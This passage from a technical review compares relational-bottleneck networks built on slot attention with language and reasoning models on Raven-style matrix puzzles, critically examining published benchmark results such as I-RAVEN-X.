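True values had the opposite effect on ALANS and NVSA, but their rules work differently. NVSA's formulas are fixed and ALANS solves for its operators afresh in each puzzle, so neither has a trained rule network that could benefit from training on noisy inputs. The idea applies better to the small rule networks that Shah and colleagues used, which learned only from the vectors of true symbols and then had to work on vectors made from pictures. Training them on the picture vectors as well might narrow the gap between the two, which was 20 points on the 3×3 grid.

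## Learned networks that can only compare objects

A relational bottleneck can give a learned network part of the benefit of explicit rules. It passes comparisons between objects to the network's later layers, but not the objects' own features. The network first has to split the picture into objects.

### Splitting a picture into objects

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced the method that these networks use to find objects. Slot attention describes a picture with a fixed number of vectors, called slots, and each slot should end up holding one object. It works as follows:

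1. An image network turns the picture into a grid of vectors, one for each place, and marks each with its position.
2. The slots start with random values.
3. Each place divides its attention among the slots according to how well it matches each one.
4. Each slot takes a weighted average of the places that attend to it and uses this to update itself.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, usually three times.

If place i matches slot j with score Mᵢⱼ, the slot's share of the place's attention is

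share(i, j) = e^(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ e^(Mᵢₗ), summed over all slots l

If a place in the image scores 2 against one slot and 0 against another, it splits its attention 88% to 12% between them. The shares add up to 100%, so one slot's share can only grow if another's shrinks. Over a few rounds, each slot tends to settle on one object.

The network trains without labels by redrawing the picture from the slots, one part from each slot. The loss is the difference between the redrawn picture and the original. All slots follow the same procedure, so any slot can hold any object.

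### Objects without a bottleneck

Mondal, Webb and Cohen (2023), in *Learning to reason over visual objects*, applied slot attention to matrix puzzles in STSN, whose accuracy varied widely between runs in Małkiński and Mańdziuk's tests. STSN splits the eight context panels and one candidate into slots, then gives all the slots to a Transformer, which scores the candidate. On I-RAVEN, with nine slots per panel, the Transformer receives 81 vectors.

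The slots made a large difference on familiar kinds of puzzle. Replacing them with a single vector per panel cut the I-RAVEN accuracy of one version of STSN from 93.4% to 71.0%. The full system scored 95.7%, but only when the redrawing loss counted 1,000 times as much as the answer loss. With equal weights, the redrawn pictures no longer resembled the originals and accuracy fell to 74.2%.

Slots helped much less with unfamiliar values. STSN scored 98.2% on PGM's neutral split but 20.4% on extrapolation, where sizes and colours come from the unseen half of the scale. Perception is unlikely to be the main cause, because Mondal and colleagues also trained the slots to redraw panels from the neutral split, which include the withheld values. But the Transformer was trained to reason only about values in the lower half. It receives everything a slot contains, so it can learn rules that work only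 for the sizes and colours in its training puzzles.

### Why comparisons carry over to new shapes

Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, illustrate the effect of a relational bottleneck with two sets of pictures that share a pattern but no objects. Suppose, similarly, that a network trains on the row circle, star, circle. The bottleneck passes on three comparisons:

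| Objects compared | Circle, star, circle | Heart, moon, heart |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | Different | Different |
| First and third | Same | Same |
| Second and third | Different | Different |

Even if hearts and moons never appeared in training, the later layers receive the same input as they did for circles and stars, so they cannot treat the new row differently. A network without the bottleneck receives vectors for a heart and a moon, and its training does not guarantee how it will handle them.

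Most of these networks compare objects with a dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. If a star is represented by (0.6, 0.8) and a moon by (0.8, −0.6), the dot product of two stars is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and that of a star and a moon is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. When every vector has length one, identical objects always give 1. The perception module still has to distinguish the new objects, because the network will treat a heart and a moon as the same shape if their vectors are nearly the same.

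Progression and arithmetic rules require more than detecting sameness. Webb and colleagues point out that two separate encoders can represent relations with a direction, such as "larger than". If one encoder turns size a into (a, 1) and the other turns size b into (−1, b), their dot product is b − a, the difference between the sizes.

The steps between sizes are enough to identify a progression, but not to tell whether the third size is the sum of the first two. Sizes 1, 2, 3 and sizes 2, 3, 4 both have steps of 1 and 1, but the third size is the sum of the other two only in the first row. To check the sum, the network needs the sizes themselves. It can get them if it has two separate encoders, because if the second encoder turns every object into (1, 0), the "comparison" is simply a. This kind of bottleneck therefore encourages the network to use relations but doesn't force it to.

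### From OCRA to Slot-Abstractor

Earlier networks with a bottleneck received objects one at a time, already cut out of the picture. One of them, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, did no better than guessing on most tasks when researchers attached slot attention to it. Slots come in random order, so the network could not tell which objects a comparison referred to.

Webb, Mondal and Cohen (2023), in *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction*, solved this with OCRA, which separates each object's features z from its position. For objects j and k it computes

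relation(j, k) = (zⱼW · zₖW) × w + position(j) + position(k)

The learned matrix W selects the features to compare. The dot product reduces the comparison to a single number, which w turns back into a vector. A Transformer is then used to find patterns among the relations. The positions identify the objects in each relation but don't encode their appearance.

OCRA needs too much memory to run on large matrix puzzles such as those in PGM. A PGM puzzle can contain 144 objects, which make about 20,000 pairs, and the Transformer has to compare the pairs with one another, which takes about 400 million comparisons. The system did not fit on a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory.

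Slot-Abstractor avoids this by giving each object one vector instead of one per pair. The vector is an average of position vectors, weighted by how well the objects' features match. In the row heart, moon, heart, the vector for the first heart would come mainly from the positions of the two hearts, and the same would be true if the hearts were circles. Several comparisons run in parallel, so the system can follow more than one rule. Its two encoders start out identical but may become different during training, so its bottleneck is the looser kind.

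### Look-up tables in place of dot products

In *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (November 2026) replaced the dot products and the Transformer with look-up tables. Their system, SLOT-DWN, sorts the slots by position and turns each slot's 64 numbers into 320 bits. Each number gets five bits, which record whether it exceeds each of five thresholds.

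A first layer of small tables compares the objects in pairs. Each table reads the same bit from both objects, so it has four possible inputs and stores an answer for each:

| Bit of first object | Bit of second object | A table that detects "same" | A table that copies the first bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network learns the tables' entries during training and applies the same tables to every pair of objects. Each table in a second layer takes four of the resulting bits as input, and the network also learns which four. The candidate's score is the number of 1s this second layer outputs.

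Training can produce the table in the last column, which passes on a feature of one object unchanged. Eren and colleagues' description of the learned rules as independent of the objects' features "by construction" is therefore too strong.

### Five training objects out of 100

The main test of these systems uses 100 characters as objects. The networks train on puzzles made from five of the characters and are tested on puzzles made from the other 95. In the same/different task, the network decides whether two objects match. In the distribution-of-three task, it chooses one of four candidates to complete a second row so that both rows contain the same three objects. Random guessing would score 50% on same/different and 25% on distribution-of-three.

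The systems in the table all rely on slot attention that had never been trained on any of the 100 characters, so they differ mainly in how they reason:

| System | Same/different, 5 training objects | Distribution-of-three, 5 training objects | Distribution-of-three, 50 training objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slots with a relation network | 77.26% | 52.10% | 96.82% |
| Slots with a Transformer (as in STSN) | 68.46% | 60.61% | 99.08% |
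| OCRA | 87.95% | 86.42% | 97.87% |
| SLOT-DWN | 98.59% | 84.43% | 98.67% |
| Slot-Abstractor | 96.36% | 95.22% | Not reported |

The relation network compares objects in pairs, like WReN, but its learned comparison can pass on any information about them. It performs far worse than the systems with a bottleneck when trained on five objects, but almost matches them when trained on 50. The bottleneck therefore seems to make up for a lack of variety in the training objects. Model size does not explain the gap, because the relation network has 1.14 million parameters on same/different, between SLOT-DWN's 1.04 million and OCRA's 2.07 million.

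Eren and colleagues took the rival scores from the OCRA paper and left out Slot-Abstractor, although they tested Slot-Abstractor on other tasks. Slot-Abstractor's published scores are higher than SLOT-DWN's on distribution-of-three and two other tasks, and lower only on same/different. SLOT-DWN did outperform OCRA when trained on even fewer objects, scoring 85.33% on same/different with two training objects, against 66.49% for OCRA.

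An independent test gave more mixed results. In *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, Puebla and Bowers (2024) trained OCRA and several other object-based networks on shapes in one style, then tested them on 13 variations, such as filled-in shapes or thicker outlines. The networks often still separated the objects, and they generalised better than a ResNet on the simpler tasks, but they struggled on the harder tasks, which require comparing one relation with another.

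### Matrices with unseen shapes

Eren and colleagues also built 3×3 matrix puzzles with one object per panel. Rules act on shape, size, shade or rotation, along rows, columns or diagonals. The training shapes are simple figures such as rectangles and triangles, and the unseen ones include stars and card suits:

| System | Parameters | One rule, familiar shapes | One rule, unseen shapes | Three rules, familiar shapes | Three rules, unseen shapes |
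|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot-Abstractor | 2.78 million | 99.53% | 92.27% | 88.27% | 78.33% |
| OCRA | 2.00 million | 98.27% | 87.54% | 84.80% | 76.87% |
| SLOT-DWN | 1.66 million | 94.42% | 83.81% | 80.27% | 70.35% |
| DeepIQ | 5.66 million | 73.30% | 70.20% | 76.00% | 73.20% |

SLOT-DWN lost about as much accuracy on unseen shapes as the two larger systems with a bottleneck, but it started from a lower accuracy. Its advantage is that its reasoning takes about 400 times less arithmetic than Slot-Abstractor's. DeepIQ, an older system with a separate network for each attribute, lost only about three points and beat SLOT-DWN on unseen shapes when there were three rules. A bottleneck is evidently not the only way to limit the loss of accuracy on new shapes.

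This test is easier than withholding an attribute–rule pair. The sizes, shades and rotations are all familiar, and each attribute follows rules in training.

### Whether the tables are symbolic

Eren and colleagues call SLOT-DWN neuro-symbolic. Its reasoning consists of exact operations on bits, and anyone can print out its tables, which isn't possible in any useful sense with a Transformer. But the bits are unnamed, and each one records only whether a learned number exceeds a threshold. No table stands for "constant" or "size", and the answer depends on a count over hundreds or thousands of table outputs. Unlike a system such as PrAE, SLOT-DWN therefore can't output a rule such as "progression applied to size".

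Eren and colleagues looked for rules inside SLOT-DWN by training simple classifiers on its internal bits. On puzzles with familiar shapes, a classifier identified the direction of the rule 67.5% of the time from the objects' bits, 80.7% from the first layer and 86.4% from the second. The bits therefore contain information about the rule's direction, but this doesn't mean that the system stores the rule in a form it could apply to another attribute.

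The contents of the first layer's tables mattered surprisingly little, as the classifier still reached 75.9% with random tables. The wiring mattered much more. When training could choose which bits each first-layer table read, instead of always pairing matching bits, accuracy on distribution-of-three fell from 84.43% to 67.09%, below the 75.12% reached with no first layer. On this evidence, SLOT-DWN is better described as a purely learned system with a useful restriction than as a neuro-symbolic system in the sense that PrAE is.

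### Programs that never receive the puzzle

The word "symbolic" needs similar care in Whitehouse's experiment on recognising constant colour. Each symbolic program there builds a graph, a set of points joined by links, that is the same for every puzzle, and does not process the matrices. The network divides its description of the puzzle among the parts of the graph, adds a fixed pattern of numbers to each part, and processes the result along the links. The program therefore determines how information is arranged but contains nothing about colour.

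In each round of the evolutionary search, once there were at least 25 networks, Whitehouse discarded the half with the lowest training accuracy. Networks with training accuracy between 80% and 90% did best on the 1,200 validation matrices, better than those that fitted the training data more closely. Fewer than 20% of the 50 ordinary networks fell in that range, compared with at least 30% of the networks with programs after the first round. By the third round, however, at least 20% of the networks with programs had training accuracy below 80%, where validation accuracy was worst.

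The comparison cannot show that the programs caused the improvement, because the ordinary networks also lacked the whole graph-processing stage, which has its own trainable layers and protection against overfitting. A version with a randomly chosen graph would have separated the effect of the programs from the effect of that stage.

### Explicit rules or restricted information

Restricting a network to comparing objects accounts for much of its accuracy when familiar relations appear between new objects. In OCRA, replacing the dot product with an unrestricted learned comparison cut accuracy from 85.31% to 63.62% on the task of choosing which of two pairs shows the same relation as a third. In *Slot Abstractors*, the equivalent change cut accuracy on distribution-of-three from 95.22% to 43.90%. Neither system had written rules in either version.

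A strict bottleneck isn't always necessary either. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses ordinary networks that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, and could do so for new objects. They needed inputs in which many numbers together represent each object. Their inner workings matched a simple symbolic procedure that compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results. A network can evidently learn something like a rule through training alone.

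The restriction did not help when the model had to apply a rule to a new attribute. On PGM, Slot-Abstractor scored 20.4% on held-out triples, 16.7% on held-out line type and 14.3% on held-out shape colour, where guessing gives 12.5%. Slot-Abstractor has to learn which features to compare, and if the colour of shapes never follows a rule in training, nothing in training teaches it to compare colours. PrAE doesn't have this weakness because its formulas are written rather than learned.

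SLOT-DWN's first layer compares every feature, whether or not training rewards it. But its second layer learns which comparisons to use, so the network would probably fail in the same way. Eren and colleagues have not yet tested it on RAVEN, I-RAVEN or PGM.

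## Language and reasoning models given the puzzles as text

The networks described so far all trained on matrix puzzles. Large language models are also purely learned, but they train on general text and are not designed for these puzzles. If they can still infer and apply the rules, a rule module may be unnecessary. Researchers usually test this by giving the model the true attribute values as text, which amounts to perfect perception.

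Outsiders can't check what GPT-3 or any other language model has trained on, so the usual split between in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests doesn't work here. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) point out in *I-RAVEN-X* that I-RAVEN's test puzzles and their solutions are openly available online. They therefore generate new puzzles that are harder in measurable ways, with longer rows, larger numbers and distracting information.

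### Turning a puzzle into numbers

In *Towards Learning to Reason*, Hersche, Camposampiero and colleagues compared the language models GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B with ARLC, the system that learns rules by filling the slots of a formula. They used 500 I-RAVEN puzzles with one centred object, where each panel is described by three numbers for type, size and colour.

In one puzzle, the colours in the first row were 8, 2, 6 and those in the second were 1, 0, 1. The third row began 8, 7. The rule is subtraction, so the answer is 1, but GPT-4 answered 6. That would be correct if the third row decreased by one each time, as it seems to when read on its own. Hersche and colleagues could explain 32 of GPT-4's 68 errors and 57 of Llama-3's 142 by rules like this, which fit only part of the matrix.

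GPT-4's score depended heavily on how they put the question:

| What GPT-4 had to do | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Choose among the eight candidates | 46.8% |
| Predict the missing panel, with all attributes in one prompt | 74.8% |
| Predict it with a separate prompt for each attribute | 91.4% |
| The same, taking the majority of seven answers | 93.2% |

When GPT-4 predicted the missing panel, a simple program picked the candidate that shared the most values with the prediction. Using a separate prompt for each attribute raised accuracy by almost 17 points, but it also gave the model the knowledge that each attribute follows its own rule, which the designers of SCL and the neuro-symbolic systems built into theirs. Sixteen solved examples made little difference to Llama-3 and lowered GPT-4's score to 86.4%.

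With the best prompts, GPT-4 almost never failed on the constant, progression and distribute-three rules. On the arithmetic rule, it predicted the right value only 73.6% of the time, and Llama-3 did so only 45.0% of the time.

Hersche and colleagues left out the grids because earlier work had found that GPT-3 could do well on them from the last row alone, which makes them a poor test of reasoning. The choice also suits ARLC, which can't learn the position rules that appear in grids.

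### Longer rows and larger numbers

I-RAVEN-X is designed to make the arithmetic harder. It keeps the four rules but has ten panels in each row and values of up to 1,000. In a sum row, the last value is the total of the other nine.

| System | Arithmetic values correct, 3×3 | Arithmetic values correct, 3×10 | Puzzles solved, 3×3 | Puzzles solved, 3×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 45.0% | 0.4% | 85.0% | 74.2% |
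| GPT-4 | 73.6% | 8.4% | 93.2% | 76.6% |
| ARLC, learned rules (average of five runs) | 99.2% | 95.3% | 98.6% | 82.8% |
| ARLC, programmed rules | 100% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The 3×10 columns are for values up to 1,000. Llama-3 got almost no arithmetic right and still solved three quarters of the puzzles, which is less odd than it looks. Type never follows arithmetic in I-RAVEN-X. If size and colour each get one of the four rules at random, 56% of puzzles contain no arithmetic, 38% contain it once and 6% twice. As on A-I-RAVEN, missing one attribute halves the chance of a right answer and missing two cuts it to a quarter. A system that fails on every arithmetic rule but gets the rest right therefore has an expected score of

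0.5625 + 0.375 × ½ + 0.0625 × ¼ = 76.6%

GPT-4 scored exactly that. On I-RAVEN-X, anything in the mid-seventies is consistent with knowing no arithmetic at all.

Both models had to answer immediately, producing about one token (a short piece of text) per value. They therefore had to add nine numbers without writing down any intermediate steps, which many people would also fail to do.

Hersche and colleagues prepared ARLC for the longer rows by increasing its slots from 12 to 22 and training it on 3×10 puzzles, though only with values up to about 50. The explicit formula helped it handle larger numbers, which it had not seen in training. Its slots refer to panels regardless of their values, so the designers only had to supply vectors for the extra numbers, without retraining the system.

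How well the learned rules carry over depends on the training puzzles, however. In the 2024 version of *Towards Learning to Reason*, learned ARLC's accuracy on arithmetic fell to 61.6% at the widest range. It rose to 95.3% during the journal's review, mainly because the model was trained on a more varied set of puzzles that contained all the rules. Even then, the learned version solved only 82.8% of the puzzles on average, so most of its remaining mistakes must involve rules other than arithmetic. The programmed version made almost no mistakes.

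### Models that write out their reasoning

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long series of reasoning steps before they answer. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, tested two from January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1. On ordinary I-RAVEN puzzles, o3-mini scored 86.6% and R1 scored 80.6%. On I-RAVEN-X, with values up to 1,000, o3-mini scored 81.0% and R1 scored 82.8%. Each model used one prompt per puzzle, compared with 21 for GPT-4, but o3-mini wrote about 7,200 tokens per puzzle.

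Camposampiero and colleagues report that the reasoning models' average accuracy on arithmetic fell from 80.5% on I-RAVEN to 63.0% on I-RAVEN-X, while the older models' fell from 59.3% to 4.4%. The two pairs of figures are not really comparable, because the older models had to produce the missing value and the reasoning models chose among the eight candidates. Half of I-RAVEN's candidates have the correct value for any given attribute, so a random choice gets the arithmetic value right 50% of the time.

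A model that worked out the answer in 26% of cases and guessed in the rest would score 63%. The same correction lowers the 80.5% on I-RAVEN to 61%, about level with the older models. It also reduces the reasoning models' lead on long rows from nearly 60 points to about 20. With values up to 100, o3-mini at its medium setting got 53.2% of the arithmetic values right and solved 77.6% of the puzzles, hardly better than a system that guesses whenever a puzzle involves arithmetic.

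The candidates were listed because seeing them steers a model towards the intended rules. In early trials, the reasoning models sometimes found genuine regularities that the puzzle generator had not put there, for example in the binary forms of the numbers. Xu and colleagues' algebraic system had the same trouble with patterns in pictures.

### Random attributes and blurred values

A real perception module has no information about which properties of a picture matter, and its readings are always somewhat uncertain. Assuming perfect perception leaves out both problems, so Camposampiero and colleagues simulate them in text.

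For the first, they add up to ten attributes with random values to every panel. For the second, they replace each number with three numbers and their probabilities. For example, 917 might become 916 with probability 0.21, 917 with probability 0.53 and 918 with probability 0.26. In the harshest version, they draw the true value's probability at random between 0.51 and 1.

| Puzzles | o3-mini | R1 | ARLC, average | ARLC, best run |
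|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10, values up to 1,000 | 81.0% | 82.8% | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| With ten random attributes | 69.8% | 77.0% | 92.6% | 98.8% |
| With blurred values | 75.6% | 63.0% | 83.9% | 85.3% |
| With both | 17.0% | 23.2% | 82.9% | 88.0% |

In published results, all three systems score lower than on I-RAVEN when the puzzles have longer rows, larger numbers, random attributes and blurring. Accuracy falls from 86.6% to 17.0% for o3-mini, from 80.6% to 23.2% for R1, and from 98.6% to 88.0% for ARLC. Longer rows and larger numbers explain almost none of the language models' decline, since on their own they lowered o3-mini's accuracy by 5.6 points and raised R1's by 2.2. Adding only random attributes lowered o3-mini's accuracy by another 11 points and adding only blurring lowered it by about 5, but adding both lowered it by 64. R1 handled random attributes better than o3-mini did, and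 blurring much worse.

ARLC's headline figures are not measured the same way. The 98.6% on I-RAVEN matches its average over five runs, but the 88.0% on the hardest puzzles is the best of five runs. Its average on those puzzles is 82.9%, so its accuracy falls by nearly 16 points rather than 11, still far less than for the reasoning models.

It is less clear that the reasoning models failed at reasoning under uncertainty, which is how Camposampiero and colleagues describe the failure. The true value always has a probability above one half, so a solver could recover the original puzzle exactly, without any probabilistic reasoning, by keeping only the most probable number in each group of three.

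The length of the prompt may matter more. A clean 3×10 puzzle has 29 context panels and eight candidates, described by 111 numbers in total. Adding ten random attributes raises the total to 481. If the values are also blurred, each becomes six numbers, and the total reaches nearly 2,900. Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that such long prompts may impair the models, and that spreading each value over three neighbouring values is a crude model of how a real perception module errs.

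The experiment's settings may also have lowered o3-mini's score. It could write at most 25,000 tokens and used about 18,500 on average on the hardest puzzles, so it may often have reached the limit. When the researchers found no answer in a model's output, they recorded the first candidate as its choice. With high reasoning effort, o3-mini used about 53,600 tokens and scored 31.0%. R1 wrote only about 7,100 tokens on these puzzles, so the limit probably doesn't explain its fall. No published results appear to cover both models on the same puzzles with the blur already rounded away, a test that would separate the effect of uncertainty from that of length.

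ARLC received help designed for this test. Camposampiero and colleagues added a step that weights each attribute according to how sure ARLC is of the rule behind it:

score = Σ (attribute's score) / H, where H = −Σ p ln p, summed over the rules

Here p is ARLC's confidence in each rule. If an attribute has one rule with a confidence of 0.96 and four with 0.01 each, H is 0.22. If no rule fits, as tends to happen with a random attribute, all five have 0.2 and H is 1.61. The first attribute then counts about seven times as much as the second. With ten random attributes, the weighting raised ARLC's average from 89.5% to 92.6%, so ARLC was fairly robust even without it.

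### A specialised solver against a general one

The most serious objection to these comparisons is that ARLC's formula suits the rules in the test. Every rule for a single centred object is a sum or difference of panel values, and I-RAVEN-X has longer rows and larger numbers but the same kinds of rule. Unlike ARLC, a language model might find a rule based on multiplication, since its training covers far more than addition.

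ARLC has also trained on these puzzles, while the language models were given at most 16 examples. This difference in training may matter more than whether the rules are explicit or learned. On the same one-object puzzles, SCL, a purely learned system, scores 99.9% from the pictures, while ARLC scores 98.4% when it learns its rules and is given the true values. A fairer comparison on I-RAVEN-X would be with a small network trained on the same numbers as ARLC, or with a language model trained further on the puzzles, but the published comparisons include neither.

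David Tena Cucala, who reviewed *Towards Learning to Reason* for the journal *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence*, found the motive for the comparison unclear. He asked why designers who already know the space of possible rules would not use inductive logic programming, an established family of methods that search for logical rules consistent with a set of examples. The authors replied that they knew of no such system for matrix puzzles and left the question for future work. They also pointed to the speed of NVSA's vectors, but speed matters less for single objects, where there is little to search.

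Tena Cucala's second objection was that turning pictures into lists of attributes removes part of the original test, because working out which attributes matter is part of the reasoning. The authors agreed that this simplifies the task, but defended it as the most favourable condition for language models, which did worse on pictures. They cited their experiments with random attributes as a partial remedy. He also doubted that extra columns make a puzzle harder, because each one gives the solver more evidence. The authors replied that extra columns help with constant rows and progressions but make arithmetic harder, and the scores support this.

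Another reviewer wanted a more balanced set of prompts. The authors then tested Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3, which did worse than the base model, scoring 79.2%, or 64.6% with solved examples. For step-by-step reasoning, they referred to their work on o3-mini and R1.

In the revised conclusion, Hersche and colleagues concede that ARLC is "tailored and trained" for this task, whereas language models are more general. They suggest combining the two, so that ARLC could carry out or check individual steps for a language model. A language model that can write and run its own programs might not need ARLC for this. A short program can easily round off the blur, ignore random attributes and add nine numbers, and by writing one the model would in effect build its own explicit rule module for each puzzle.

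### Newer models on text matrices

Newer models have long since replaced o3-mini and R1. The researchers' October 2025 summary reported only these models and older ones, and there seem to be no published I-RAVEN-X scores for newer models. The results above therefore describe models from early 2025 and shouldn't be taken as the limit of what language models can do.

The nearest recent evidence uses different puzzles. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 200 matrices made of letters and strings. The models either chose among eight options or wrote the missing string themselves:

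| Solver | Choosing an option | Writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| Human volunteers | 43.0% | 44.4% |

The best models match or exceed people on these puzzles, but the human scores come from only nine volunteers per format, and each model's score has a margin of error of about seven points either way because it was tested on only 200 puzzles. None of the three models in the table comes close to solving every puzzle. Newer models have since replaced them, so these scores are out of date.

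Longer reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy. Haznitrama and colleagues switched off reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast because the models used up their output limits and scored worse with it. Among models that allow reasoning to be turned off, doing so raised accuracy on the multiple-choice version, and the researchers suggest that the wrong options confuse models that think about them for too long. On I-RAVEN-X, however, GPT-4 and Llama-3 could barely add without written steps. The benefit of written reasoning probably depends on whether the difficulty lies in calculating or in choosing between plausible rules.

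### Models that look at the pictures

Haznitrama and colleagues also gave the models 140 RAVEN puzzles as pictures, twenty from each configuration. The models did worse on these than on text. People did better on pictures, scoring about 81% by the researchers' figure (Zhang's own is 84.4%) and less than 45% on text. The text puzzles are not transcriptions of the pictures, so the models' gap doesn't measure perception alone. The gap may also be understated, because the original RAVEN candidates let a solver find the answer by counting.

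The models' written reasoning contained two kinds of mistakes. Some were errors of perception, such as describing shapes that weren't in the picture. Others were errors of reasoning, in which models overlooked a simple rule such as XOR in favour of grand ideas like a "symmetry grid", or named the right rules for each attribute and then wrote a string that broke them.

A correct answer can also rest on poor reasoning. In *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?*, Sule, Ince and colleagues (2026) had one model grade the explanations that other models wrote for visual puzzles. On the PuzzleVQA set, the small model Qwen3-VL-Flash gave the right answer 89% of the time, but its explanations scored only 50 out of 100 for logical consistency. The result is weak evidence about solving because the prompts included the correct answer, which probably explains the 89%.

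Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, checked the stated rules by hand. They used the 480 ARC-style puzzles of ConceptARC, in which the solver applies the change it has inferred to a new grid. Models had to state the rule as well as produce the grid:

| Solver | Grids as text | Grids as pictures | Pictures, with Python |
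|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | Not tested | 73.0% | Not tested |

Given the puzzles as text, o3 solved slightly more than people did from pictures, but the models' rules matched the intended idea considerably less often than people's. In one puzzle the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the code number of their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. The code numbers were an arbitrary way of writing colours as text, so the text contained a pattern that no one would see in the picture, much like the binary patterns that reasoning models found in I-RAVEN-X.

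With pictures, by contrast, accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. They often stated the rule and then failed to draw the grid, partly because they misjudged how many rows and columns it had. A grid counts as correct only if every cell matches, so misreading lowers scores more than it would in a choice among eight candidates. In over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, the grid followed from the stated rule, so the rules are a reasonable guide to how the models solved the puzzles.
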